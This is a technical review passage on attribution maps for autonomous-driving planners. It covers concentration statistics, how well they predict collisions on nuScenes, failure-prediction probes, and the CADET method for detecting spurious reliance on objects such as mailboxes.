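In the example, noise² is 4σ²/K, or 0.25 square metres. If the measured distance is 0.7 metres, the corrected squared distance is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 square metres, which corresponds to a true shift of about 0.49 metres. Some corrected values will be negative, and the tester should keep them when averaging over scenes, because replacing them with zero would bring back the bias.

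Deciding which of many objects matter requires a stricter threshold than testing one object. If a scene has 15 irrelevant objects and each has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one will exceed it in 54 per cent of scenes, assuming independent errors. To set a stricter threshold, the tester can make 15 comparisons between unchanged runs, record the largest difference, and repeat the process many times. An object counts as relevant only if its effect exceeds 95 per cent of the recorded differences.

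Using the same seed before and after an edit removes some of the noise, but it can also mislead. Two runs on the same image will match exactly, so any change after the edit can look like evidence that the edited region matters. Yet even a trivial edit could change one sampled word in a VLA's reasoning, and with it the rest of the output. A better control is to edit an unimportant patch of the same size, with the same range of seeds, which measures the noise and the effect of making any edit together.

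### Checks before computing statistics

Before using a set of maps to compare planners or predict risk, a tester can run these checks on a sample of frames:

1. Repeat each map with new seeds and, for random masking, with new masks. Discard differences no larger than those between repeated runs.
2. Repeat the map with at least two fill-ins, such as blur and inpainting. Compare the effect of each top region with that of same-sized edits to unimportant areas.
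3. Replace the planner's weights with random numbers. The map should change, and the comparison should use the signed scores as well as the picture.
4. Check that insertion and deletion scores beat those of random rankings of the same regions.
5. Remove the leading objects in pairs, and add them one at a time to an empty version of the scene.
6. Train one planner with a planted shortcut and another without it, and confirm the difference by adding the cue to new frames. The maps should mark the cue for the first planner and not for the second.

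The last check takes the most work because it requires training two planners, but it is the only one of the six with a known right answer. It should include a small cue, such as a mailbox, because an attribution method that finds a large striped pattern may still miss a cue of a few dozen pixels.

The tester also has to report which frames failed. Fog, darkness and dense traffic are likely to make maps less reliable, so discarding those frames could remove many of the most dangerous scenes from the statistics.

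## Measures of concentration and how well they predict risk

A validation set contains thousands of frames, each with its own attribution map, so a tester has to reduce each map to a few numbers to compare them. Yang and colleagues proposed three statistics that measure how concentrated the attribution is, and tested whether these statistics predict bad plans.

The statistics do predict bad plans better than chance. It is much less clear that they do so because concentrated reliance is dangerous.

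### Three measures of concentration

The maps come from the coarse-to-fine search, which scores every pixel in the six images. Yang and colleagues take the absolute value of each score and divide it by the sum of all the absolute values. This gives each pixel a share p(c, u, v) of the attribution, where c is the camera and (u, v) is the position in its image.

Attribution entropy measures how evenly the attribution covers the six images together:

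H = −Σ p(c, u, v) · ln p(c, u, v)

With natural logarithms, the entropy H is measured in nats. If N pixels share the attribution equally and the others have none, H is ln N. A nuScenes frame has 8.64 million pixels, so the maximum is about 16.0 nats. If the attribution is spread evenly over 1 per cent of the pixels, the entropy is about 11.4 nats. The difference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whatever the size of the images.

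Within-camera spatial variance measures how far the attribution in each image lies from its own centre:

σ² = Σ_c s_c · Σ_(u,v) p(u, v | c) · ‖r(u, v) − r̄_c‖²

Here s_c is camera c's share of the attribution, p(u, v | c) is a pixel's share within its camera, r is the pixel's position and r̄_c is the average position, weighted by attribution. A low value means the attribution in each image clusters around one place.

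The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, measures how unevenly the attribution falls on the C cameras:

Gini = Σ_c Σ_c′ |s_c − s_c′| / (2C)

Suppose the six cameras have shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The absolute differences between all ordered pairs add up to 7.32, and dividing by 12 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.61. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and reaches its maximum for six cameras, 5/6 or about 0.83, when one camera has everything.

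If concentrated reliance is dangerous, as Yang and colleagues suppose, then low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient are warning signs. The table gives all three for invented attribution maps. In every row except the first, 5,000 pixels share the attribution equally, in one or more square spots. The variance column gives the square root of the variance, in pixels.

| Where the attribution falls | Entropy | Root of variance | Gini |
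|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all six images | 16.0 nats | 530 pixels | 0 |
| One spot in the front image | 8.5 nats | 29 pixels | 0.83 |
| Two spots 1,200 pixels apart in the front image | 8.5 nats | 600 pixels | 0.83 |
| One spot in each of two images | 8.5 nats | 20 pixels | 0.67 |
| One spot in each of the six images | 8.5 nats | 12 pixels | 0 |

Attribution concentrated in two small spots on opposite sides of an image has a higher variance than attribution spread evenly over the whole image, although the spots cover only 0.35 per cent of it. A planner that depends on a signal at the far left and a pedestrian at the far right would therefore be rated broad by variance and narrow by entropy. The three statistics were also nearly uncorrelated across the nuScenes frames, where no two of them had a rank correlation stronger than 0.12 for any planner.

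The entropy depends mostly on the pattern within each image. The division between cameras can change it by at most ln 6, or 1.8 nats. If the pattern within each image has the same entropy, moving from equal shares to the uneven ones in the Gini example lowers the total entropy by about 0.7 nats.

None of the three statistics measures how much the plan depends on the images, because the shares always add up to 1. If four equal-sized regions have scores of 8, 6, 2 and 0 metres in one frame and 8, 6, 2 and 0 centimetres in another, the statistics are identical, although in the second frame the planner may be driving almost entirely from its speed and navigation command. The statistics also drop the signs of the scores, so a region that lowered the search's score counts the same as one that raised it.

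Superpixel size limits how narrow a map can look. Every pixel in a superpixel has the same score, so if a tester divides the six images into 300 superpixels of equal size, the entropy cannot fall below 10.3 nats. Reliance on a pair of brake lights would look the same as reliance on the whole rear of the car. Isolating a spot of 5,000 pixels would take about 1,700 superpixels and many more planner runs.

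Measures of concentration cannot distinguish a planner that relies on brake lights from one that relies on a mailbox. To tell them apart, a tester needs an independent judgement of which input regions are relevant, such as the physics-based estimate in *CADET*.

### The test on nuScenes

Yang and colleagues computed the statistics for three planners with published weights (BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD) on the nuScenes validation set. According to *RiskWorld* (2026), the set has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes, and 5,119 of the frames have complete annotations of the following seconds.

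In this open-loop test, the two outcomes to predict were the plan's ADE and a predicted collision, meaning that the car's outline at any planned waypoint overlaps the recorded position of an obstacle.

The collision label is rough because overlap is checked only at waypoints. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres between waypoints, so it could pass through a crossing cyclist between two checks. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) describes a simulated collision that an overlap test missed. It also found, on a set of at most 15 clips, that VAD ranked as safer than UniAD by overlap rate but less safe by a finer risk score.

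Yang and colleagues calculated each statistic's rank correlation with ADE and its AUROC for predicted collisions. They then combined the statistics in a weighted sum, fitting the weights with ridge regression for ADE and logistic regression for collisions. Each cell in the table shows the correlation, followed by the AUROC.

| Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.29, 0.72 | 0.22, 0.69 | 0.04, 0.61 |
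| Spatial variance | 0.09, 0.62 | 0.20, 0.68 | 0.30, 0.72 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14, 0.65 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.05, 0.60 |
| All three statistics | 0.31, 0.77 | 0.30, 0.77 | 0.31, 0.77 |
| Object layout | 0.14, 0.61 | 0.03, 0.55 | 0.23, 0.64 |
| All three and object layout | 0.37, 0.79 | 0.31, 0.77 | 0.35, 0.80 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the combined AUROC extend about 0.04 either way, so it is clearly better than guessing. The link with ADE is weak, since a rank correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

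"Object layout" combines three controls, each matched to one attribution statistic: the number of visible objects, how far apart they are within each image, and how unevenly they are spread across the cameras. If the attribution statistics only measured where the objects were, these controls should have predicted about as well. They were much worse at predicting collisions on all three planners, which is good evidence against that explanation. The gap was smaller for GenAD's ADE, 0.23 against 0.31.

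The results also held on new scenes. Yang and colleagues fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested them on the rest, using 20 random splits. The average AUROC was 0.76 for BridgeAD and 0.78 for the other two, and the correlations with ADE were between 0.30 and 0.34. Splitting by scene matters because frames half a second apart are nearly identical. However, the test scenes came from the same two cities and cameras as the scenes used for fitting.

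A tester would probably use such a score to choose which frames to inspect. When Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of held-out frames with the highest predicted ADE, they caught 40 to 42 per cent of the tenth with the highest actual ADE. With about 1,200 held-out frames, they found about 50 of the worst 120 and missed about 70. When they flagged a fifth of the frames, they caught 61 to 64 per cent of the worst tenth. Slightly under a third of the flagged frames were in that tenth, compared with a tenth if frames were flagged at random. Some of the frames with the highest ADE may be harmless, since ADE also counts safe departures from what the human driver did.

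Yang and colleagues then replaced their maps with maps from RISE, which masks regions at random instead of searching. The combined AUROC fell to 0.64 for BridgeAD, 0.65 for UniAD and 0.73 for GenAD. RISE's maps had done worse on the insertion and deletion tests, so the drop fits the idea that more faithful maps give better predictions.

The swap is a weaker check than it may appear, because both methods used the same regions and hid them in the same way. If a planner reacts strangely to the masks, both sets of maps will show it. Under RISE, the AUROC of spatial variance on UniAD also fell from 0.68 to 0.51, and the strongest statistic on GenAD changed from the variance to the Gini coefficient.

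### Whether concentration explains the predictions

The published numbers do not show whether concentrated or scattered attribution went with bad plans. Yang and colleagues aligned the signs in their tables so that a larger value always means more risk, and did not report the raw directions or the fitted weights. BridgeAD's AUROC of 0.72 for entropy could therefore mean either that a random collision frame had lower entropy than a random good frame 72 per cent of the time, or that it had higher entropy that often.

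The over-reliance hypothesis predicts lower entropy. Higher entropy would suggest nearly the opposite, perhaps that the planner had no clear evidence, as in fog. An appendix lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that may accompany risk. That would contradict the hypothesis for spatial variance, but the phrase is too brief to be conclusive. Either direction could provide a useful warning, but if scattered attribution is the bad sign, a developer who trained a planner to spread its attribution more widely would make things worse.

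The strongest statistic also differs by planner. Entropy did best on BridgeAD and UniAD, but on GenAD spatial variance did best and entropy had almost no relationship with ADE. Yang and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines which measure matters, and that the nearly equal combined scores show a signal exists in all three planners. That seems reasonable, but it means a tester has to fit new weights for each planner, which requires frames on which that planner is already known to fail.

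Simpler measurements sometimes predicted error better than the attribution statistics did. In a second set of controls, Yang and colleagues tested ten properties of the scene, including the car's speed, the number of objects within 5 metres and the number of approaching vehicles. On UniAD, the car's speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.40 with ADE, compared with 0.30 for the three attribution statistics together. Speed correlates with ADE partly because misjudging speed by 10% produces a larger error in metres when the car is moving faster.

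Speed, however, predicted UniAD's collisions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Adding the attribution statistics to the ten controls raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79 and the correlation with ADE from 0.41 to 0.48, so on UniAD the statistics contain information that the controls lack.

The corresponding result for GenAD is hard to trust. The model that combined all ten controls had an AUROC of 0.48 for collisions, slightly worse than guessing, while speed alone reached 0.65. A logistic regression should not do this much worse than its best input on frames it was fitted to. Missing values may be the cause, since several controls are undefined in scenes without a suitable object. Whatever the reason, the comparison probably makes the controls look weaker on GenAD than they are.

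None of the 13 controls records whether the car is turning, which could matter a great deal. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) tried to predict when VAD's planned direction would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The navigation command alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. On strongly curved paths, every predictor they tried was close to chance.

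Turning could also change the attribution, such as by shifting some of it to the side cameras. The statistics would then predict errors by detecting turns rather than fragile reliance. The controls also omit darkness, rain and the distance to the car ahead. Yang and colleagues could check for this by calculating the AUROC separately for turns, straight driving and night scenes.

A more basic gap is that Yang and colleagues measured errors and collisions only on complete images. The hypothesis is that concentrated plans fail when they lose the region they depend on, but that region was usually still visible in these images. High concentration could therefore occur with good plans on nuScenes and still be dangerous on the road. The statistics could also predict errors on nuScenes without identifying the planners that a hidden region would endanger.

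A direct test would compare frames with high and low entropy, matched for speed, manoeuvre and light. In each frame, the tester would hide the most important region and, separately, an unimportant region of the same size as a control, then count how often the new plan led to a collision. Measuring only how far the plan moved would be partly circular, because the search chooses regions whose removal moves the plan.

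### What an AUROC of 0.77 means when bad frames are rare

AUROC measures how well a score ranks bad frames above good ones, regardless of how rare bad frames are. Because testers see many good frames for each bad one, a score with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose the scores of good frames follow a bell curve, and the scores of bad frames follow a curve of the same width, shifted upward by δ standard deviations. In that case

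AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a shift of 1.04. If the tester sets the threshold so that it flags 20 per cent of good frames, it lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average good frame and 0.20 below the average bad one, so it catches 58 per cent of the bad frames.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 frames are bad. The score flags 58 of the 100 bad frames and 1,980 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 3 per cent of the flagged frames are bad. The table shows the results for stricter thresholds and for a better score.

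| Good frames flagged | AUROC 0.77: bad frames caught | AUROC 0.77: flags that are right | AUROC 0.92: bad frames caught | AUROC 0.92: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 3% | 87% | 4% |
| 5% | 27% | 5% | 63% | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 37% | 27% |

Even with the setting in the top left corner of the table, a tester finds 58 bad frames by inspecting 2,038, whereas a random search would take about 5,800. The same setting, used as an alarm in a car that processes two frames a second, would give about 24 false warnings a minute.

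Yang and colleagues do not report how many nuScenes frames had a predicted collision, so readers cannot calculate from their AUROC what share of collision flags would be correct. Their figures for flagging frames by ADE look much better than the 3 per cent in this example, mainly because they defined a tenth of all frames as bad.

Real results also show that the share of correct flags depends on how common collisions are. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a collision predictor on nuScenes and on simulated near-crashes. For UniAD on nuScenes, where about 8 per cent of frames counted as collisions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.80. With the threshold set to catch half the collisions, 31 per cent of its flags were correct. On the near-crashes, the AUROC was lower, at 0.71,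 but 68 per cent of the flags were correct at the same catch rate because 46 per cent of the cases were collisions.

Predictors with the same AUROC can also differ in accuracy among their highest scores, which a tester would look at first. On nuScenes, a simpler predictor that used only UniAD's features for its own plan had the same AUROC as the full version, 0.80. When each caught 30 per cent of the collisions, 34 per cent of the simpler predictor's flags were right, compared with 45 per cent of the full version's.

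### Earlier predictors based on attribution maps

Attempts to predict a driving model's failures predate today's end-to-end planners. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) recorded where a camera-based driving model differed from human drivers, then trained a second model to predict those differences so it could warn the driver early.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a network to predict the steering error of PilotNet from its attribution maps. PilotNet is a small network that turns one front-camera image into a steering angle, and the error predictor had the same design. To give the predictor enough errors to learn from, they made the training maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet.

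They then checked how often the second network caught errors of more than 5 degrees, using either the maps or the original images.

| Steering angle | Caught from attribution maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30 to 60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60 to 90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot on gentle bends but not at all on the sharpest ones. Mohseni and colleagues do not report false alarms, so the map version may have caught more errors partly by giving more warnings. Their network also used the whole map, so it is unclear whether it learned anything about concentration.

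*ThirdEye* reduced the maps to single numbers. In this study, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, monitored DAVE-2, another network that steers from one camera, as it drove laps in a simulator. They made each map by adding noise to the image 20 times and averaging the gradients. They then tried three scores:

- the average brightness of the map, where brighter pixels have more influence on the steering;
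- the change in the map since the previous frame, averaged over its pixels;
- the error of a network that had learned to compress and rebuild maps from normal driving, which should be high for unusual maps.

Each score had a threshold that about 5 per cent of normal driving would exceed. The test covered 51 laps in bad weather or poor light and 20 laps with faulty versions of DAVE-2, with 349 failures in all. Three seconds before a failure, the score based on changes caught 98 per cent of them, and 44 per cent of its warnings were correct. SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images, caught 75 per cent, and 27 per cent of its warnings were correct.

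These results are impressive, but the laps contained about five failures each, and far fewer of the warnings would be right for a planner that rarely fails. The share also varied with the kind of failure, from about 70 per cent for the faulty models to 30 per cent in the most severe weather. The task tested, keeping a car in its lane using one camera, is also much simpler than planning around traffic with six. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which uses ThirdEye for comparison, describes ThirdEye's scores as promising but "only a proxy of the true uncertainty".

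ThirdEye provides little evidence that concentration is dangerous. None of its three scores is an entropy, although Yang and colleagues describe it as using the entropy of attention maps. The average brightness is the same whether the bright pixels are clustered or spread out. The score based on changes, as Stocco and colleagues define it, equals the change in average brightness, so it stays at zero if a bright area only moves from the road to the sky.

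Stocco and colleagues also expected the opposite from Yang and colleagues. In Stocco's example, the map highlights the two edges of the lane during normal driving, but much of the attribution has moved to the background shortly before the car leaves the road. Stocco and colleagues therefore associate failure with scattered attribution, which would raise the entropy. Both expectations could be right for different failures. For example, attribution might scatter in fog but narrow to a single spot when a planner follows a misleading sign.

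### Predictors that use the planner's features or its path

Newer predictors skip the attribution map and use values the planner has already calculated. Xiong and colleagues train a small network to predict whether the planner's plan leads to a collision, using the planner's internal features for that plan and for each road user, without changing the planner.

On VAD, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the version that used only the plan features. On UniAD, adding the features for other road users did not improve the AUROC. A rule that compared the planned path with the planner's own forecasts of other road users did little better than guessing on either planner.

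Attribution might reveal some risks that the predictor misses. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, so the predictor had no features for the bus and missed the collision. An attribution search can still hide the part of the image that contains the bus and measure whether the plan changes. If the plan does not change, the attribution map gives the bus a low score, but a tester would have to know the bus was there to see the problem.

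Xiong and colleagues also found that their results on simulated scenes were almost perfect when the training and test frames came from the same sequences. A predictor can easily learn to recognise a scene, so Yang and colleagues' results on held-out scenes are more valuable. Yang and colleagues' method also fits only three weights, which leaves much less room for memorising scenes than training a network does.

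Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) later tested such a predictor in closed loop. Their paper, *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, shares three authors with Yang and colleagues' paper. They ran DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD on the Bench2Drive routes and labelled the two seconds before each collision, traffic violation or departure from the route. Their probe scores each internal feature vector linearly and combines the scores, emphasising the highest. Its AUROC was 0.83 for DriveTransformer, 0.87 for UniAD and 0.85 for VAD.

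With thresholds fixed in advance, the probe gave a warning before 69 to 72 per cent of the first failures on new routes, while flagging 2.7 to 6.4 per cent of good frames. Warnings came an average of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds before the failure, counting missed failures as zero. Braking at 4 metres per second squared for 1.1 seconds slows a car by 4.4 metres per second, which would make many collisions less severe but prevent fewer of them.

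The probe adds at most 2.7 per cent to the planner's running time, so unlike the coarse-to-fine search, it could run in a moving car. Liang and colleagues did not compare the probe with the attribution statistics, so nobody has tested the two approaches on the same failures.

A predictor of planning error may not need the planner's internal features. Advani and colleagues gave a small network only 24 numbers for each frame: the car's state, its navigation command and the six waypoints of VAD's plan. On nuScenes, the network predicted whether ADE would exceed 2 metres with an AUROC of 0.92. Using VAD's internal planning features alone gave 0.87, and adding them to the 24 numbers did not help.

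Predicting ADE from the planned path is partly circular, because ADE is computed from that path. So Advani and colleagues also tried predicting outcomes that depend on information missing from the 24 numbers. The AUROC was 0.82 for predicting which plans touched the edge of the road where the human's path did not. It was only 0.70 for predicting which plans passed within a metre of another road user, and the internal features did no better.

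The table shows these results alongside those of Yang and colleagues. The predictors can't be ranked against each other because what they had to predict differs too much.

| Study | Input to the predictor | What it predicts | Planner and test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Three attribution statistics | Overlap with an obstacle | BridgeAD, UniAD, GenAD; nuScenes, held-out scenes | 0.76 to 0.78 |
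| Xiong and colleagues | Features for the plan and road users | Collision, or passing within a safety distance | UniAD, VAD; nuScenes | 0.80, 0.92 |
| Liang and colleagues | Features for road users, the car and the map | Failure within two seconds | DriveTransformer, UniAD, VAD; Bench2Drive | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Advani and colleagues | Car's state, command and planned path | ADE above 2 metres | VAD; nuScenes | 0.92 |
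| Advani and colleagues | Car's state, command and planned path | Passing within 1 metre of a road user | VAD; nuScenes | 0.70 |

Yang and colleagues left the planned path out of their controls because it is closely related to ADE and collisions. That was sensible for testing whether attribution merely reflects the layout of the scene. A tester, however, needs to know whether hundreds or thousands of extra planner runs per frame improve on information that is already available. To find out, someone would have to test Advani and colleagues' 24 numbers with and without the three statistics on the same frames.

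The attribution statistics seem most likely to help predict collisions. The 24 numbers contain no information about other road users, and they were weakest at predicting near misses. Attribution depends on what is in the images, so it could supply some of the missing information. For large path errors, the 24 already available numbers reach an AUROC of 0.92, which leaves little room for improvement.

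Unlike the predictors that need less compute, an attribution map also lets a tester pick out the regions of the image that seem to have shaped the plan and check whether any of them should have. A high score from Liang and colleagues' probe is a reason to examine a frame, but it does not identify a part of the image.

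## Telling necessary focus from spurious focus

An attribution map can show that a plan depends mostly on one small part of the images, but a tester still has to judge whether the plan should depend on it. Several planners drive better when they concentrate on a small part of their input, so a narrow focus alone is a poor reason to reject a planner. To judge the focus, the tester needs to know which parts of the scene matter. People can mark these parts by hand, or software can estimate them from geometry.

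### Planners that benefit from a narrow focus

An early example is *Perceive, Attend, and Drive* (2020), whose planner learns a mask that blocks most of its input. Training adjusts the mask to improve the plan, whereas earlier research had used such masks only for perception. A mask that blocked 95 per cent of the input cut the collision rate by a fifth, from 0.639 to 0.511 per cent. Blocking 99 per cent gave worse results than blocking 95, presumably because the mask then hid things the planner needed.

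A sparse mask can also select the wrong things. In one training setting, the network learned a shortcut and gave no attention to any road user. The lower collision rate is only suggestive for camera planners, because this planner used laser scans and maps instead of cameras and the tests were open-loop.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera planner to use features that each respond to a small area. They started from TCP, which drives in the CARLA simulator with one front camera, and added a term to its training loss:

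L_div = −Σ_positions max_maps ŝ(map, position)

A feature map records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position in the image. The values ŝ add up to 1 for the strongest map and to less than 1 for weaker maps.

Suppose two maps each have four positions and values that sum to 1. If both respond evenly everywhere, the largest value at each position is 0.25, and these maxima add up to 1. They also add up to 1 if both maps respond only at the same position, but they add up to 2 whenever the maps respond at entirely different positions. With many maps, each has to be narrow to avoid overlapping the others, so the loss rewards maps that are individually narrow but together cover different places.

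The planner's driving score rose from 58.6 to 70.7 on the public CARLA Leaderboard, whose routes are secret. On another set of routes, it ran a quarter as many red lights but more stop signs (0.14 per kilometre, up from 0.09). Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain that most of those stop signs were painted on the road, where a faster car has less time to respond to them.

They credit the better driving to a sharper focus on relevant objects, but their measurements suggest that the focus also became broader. They compared maps of the planner's strongest features with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In four simulated towns, the area highlighted in the maps covered 27 to 33 per cent of these boxes, up from 6 to 9 per cent. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the highlighted area lay inside a box, both before and after the change. Because coverage at least tripled while this share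 stayed roughly the same, the highlighted area probably grew by a similar factor. The planner may have improved because many narrow features together covered more of the scene.

*VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how much a plan depends on a small part of the input. Its planner divides the images from three forward-facing cameras into 1,530 cells and, in each cell, combines features from a vision-language model with features from a model that estimates 3D shape. The planner scored 25.9 in the HUGSIM simulator, compared with 10.7 to 21.2 for three other planners.

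The researchers ranked the cells by attention weight, replaced some of them with the average features from the same camera, and recomputed the plan.

| Cells replaced | Average shift of the waypoints |
|---|---|
| Top 5% by attention | 0.717 m |
| Random 5% | 0.066 m |
| Bottom 5% | 0.0009 m |
| Cells along the human driver's path | 0.414 m |
| The same number of random cells | 0.043 m |

Replacing cells confirmed that the plan depends heavily on about 77 of them, a useful check because attention weights can be misleading. Much of that reliance seems to be on the road the car is about to use. The cells along the path make up only 2.2 per cent of the grid, yet replacing them moved the plan more than half as far as replacing the top 5 per cent did.

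The evidence comes from only twelve scenes, and the paper does not describe what the other heavily weighted cells show. Heavily weighted cells may also differ more from the average than sky cells do, in which case the replacement alters them more.

The same test is a reason to be careful with the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly attribution is spread across the cameras. When the planner had to go straight, the front camera received 59.5 per cent of the attention. The front-left camera received 36.9 per cent in left turns and 15.1 per cent in right turns. If attribution shifts in the same way, the coefficient will change with the manoeuvre even when the planner always uses the right evidence.

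*TuringPAI* provides another case of harmless concentration. The compressed version of its planner tended to have more concentrated attribution maps than the full version, but its average path errors stayed within 1.2 per cent of the full version's.

### Learning where people focus

*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to identify the object that matters most before it plans. Software first selected risky scenes and candidate objects from NAVSIM's training data. A person then chose one object in each scene and marked its position. These labels cover 13.1 per cent of the training scenes, mainly those where one object helps to explain the driving decision.

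The model learned to describe the object, point to a patch of the image, and then write a plan and waypoints. The table compares versions of the model before reinforcement learning.

| How the model refers to the object | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 87.6 |
| Written coordinates | 88.3 |
| Pointer to a patch, without the patch's visual features | 88.6 |
| Pointer to a patch, with its visual features | 88.9 |

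After reinforcement learning, the full version scored 91.1 and the version with ordinary reasoning 90.2. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of their own planner three times each, and scores on the same test differed by at most 0.3 points within a version. The overall gain of 1.3 points is therefore probably real, but the steps of 0.3 points may be due to chance.

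Another weakness of the comparison is that every version except the first had extra training in locating objects. The full version scored 88.6 without that training, so the human labels and the pointer still seem to help.

Liu and colleagues did not remove the chosen object to check whether the plan depended on it. A model can name the right object and still base its plan on something else. Manalu and colleagues found this when they edited the written reasoning of other driving models and the models' paths barely changed.

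VLG-Drive would count as narrow on a concentration score because 5% of the cells have so much influence, but many of those cells probably show the road ahead. A mask that ignores every road user could be exactly as sparse as one that selects the right ones, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of relevance.

### How CADET scores an object

CADET, from Guo and colleagues, compares an object's influence on the plan with an estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car. It works on a trained planner without changing its weights:

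1. Run the planner and save its plan and its internal list of detected objects.
2. Remove one object from the list, run the planning stage again, and measure how far the plan moves relative to its size. Repeat this for every object.
3. Divide each result by the largest one in the frame, which gives an influence I between 0 and 1.
4. Calculate the object's physical plausibility ρ from its position, speed and class.
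5. Combine the two in a score, and flag the object if the score is above 0.5.

The plausibility is

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The path relevance π measures how much the object, or its predicted motion, overlaps the corridor the car can drive through. The urgency τ rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision shrinks, and is 0 if the object is not on a collision course with the car. The class weight ω is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

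Suppose a car directly ahead in the lane is detected with 90 per cent confidence and has a class weight of 1. It overlaps the corridor completely, so its plausibility is ρ = 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9. A mailbox three metres to the side does not overlap the corridor and has no predicted collision, so its plausibility is 0 at any detection confidence.

The score is

score = I · (1 − ρ) · (1 + λσ)

and CADET sets it to zero if ρ is at least 0.6. The last factor raises the score of an object whose influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain. Here σ measures that variation and λ sets its weight. A single frame provides no estimate of σ, so this factor played no part in the main synthetic test.

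The table applies the formula to average values from that test, leaving out the last factor.

| Object | Influence | Plausibility | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 | Protected |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0 | Protected |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |

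A rule based on influence alone would flag the car, the pedestrian and the mailbox, while one based on plausibility alone would flag the tree, which the planner ignores. CADET flags only the mailbox, because the plan depends on it even though it could not affect the planner's own car. The billboard's average influence is low because the planner reacted to it only in sunny scenes, which were about a third of the total. If its influence was zero in the other scenes, it was about 0.75 in the sunny ones, which is high enough to flag.

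CADET can flag a real obstacle because its measure of plausibility, ρ, depends partly on the detector's confidence, which can fall in fog. This contradicts Guo and colleagues' statement that the cut-off at 0.6 guarantees that CADET never flags a physically plausible object. Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane and the detector is only 40 per cent confident. With full overlap and a class weight of 1, ρ is 0.4. If this car has the most influence in the frame, its score is 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6, and CADET flags it even though the planner must not ignore it.

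This matters most if CADET runs while the car is driving. Guo and colleagues propose test-time causal masking, which removes every flagged object from the list and plans again. In the fog example, masking would have removed the main reason to brake. If a tester used the score only to choose frames for inspection, the same flag would just add one frame to inspect.

### A test with planted shortcuts

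Real recordings do not show which of a planner's dependencies are spurious, so Guo and colleagues built an artificial test called SpurGen. It has 400 simple scenes in sun, rain or darkness, with about 1,790 objects. The scenes are lists of positions, speeds and classes, without images.

Guo and colleagues used a simple program in place of the planner. It brakes for vehicles closing in ahead, vehicles cutting in and pedestrians. They also gave it two shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in every environment and for billboards in the sun. About 265 objects trigger one of these shortcuts, and a good audit should flag only those objects.

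The table compares four rules for flagging objects. Precision is the share of flagged objects that triggered a shortcut, recall is the share of shortcut-triggering objects that the rule flagged, and F1 combines the two. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | About 470 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | About 1,030 |
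| Influence that varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | About 430 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | About 12 |

The rule that compares environments missed the mailboxes because the planner braked for them everywhere. It also wrongly flagged pedestrians, because the planner drove more cautiously around them at night. CADET's F1 stayed at or above 0.90 when Guo and colleagues added noise to the objects' positions, speeds and detection confidence, which is some evidence that it can handle uncertain detections.

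CADET's advantage here comes partly from the test's design. The artificial planner brakes for vehicles that are in its path and have a short time to collision, and the plausibility formula uses the same two quantities. The test therefore shows that the method works when these quantities determine which objects are relevant, but it provides little evidence about objects that matter for other reasons.

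The planted shortcuts were also fairly strong. When Guo and colleagues weakened them, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61, although the next-best rule reached only 0.33. Any shortcuts in a real planner that performs well on ordinary roads may be more like the weakened ones.

Guo and colleagues also found a flaw in an obvious test of whether masking helps. The test removes every object with low plausibility and checks that the plan stays the same. But if the mask has already removed all those objects, the test changes nothing, so the planner gets a perfect stability score of 1.00 even if some of the objects mattered.

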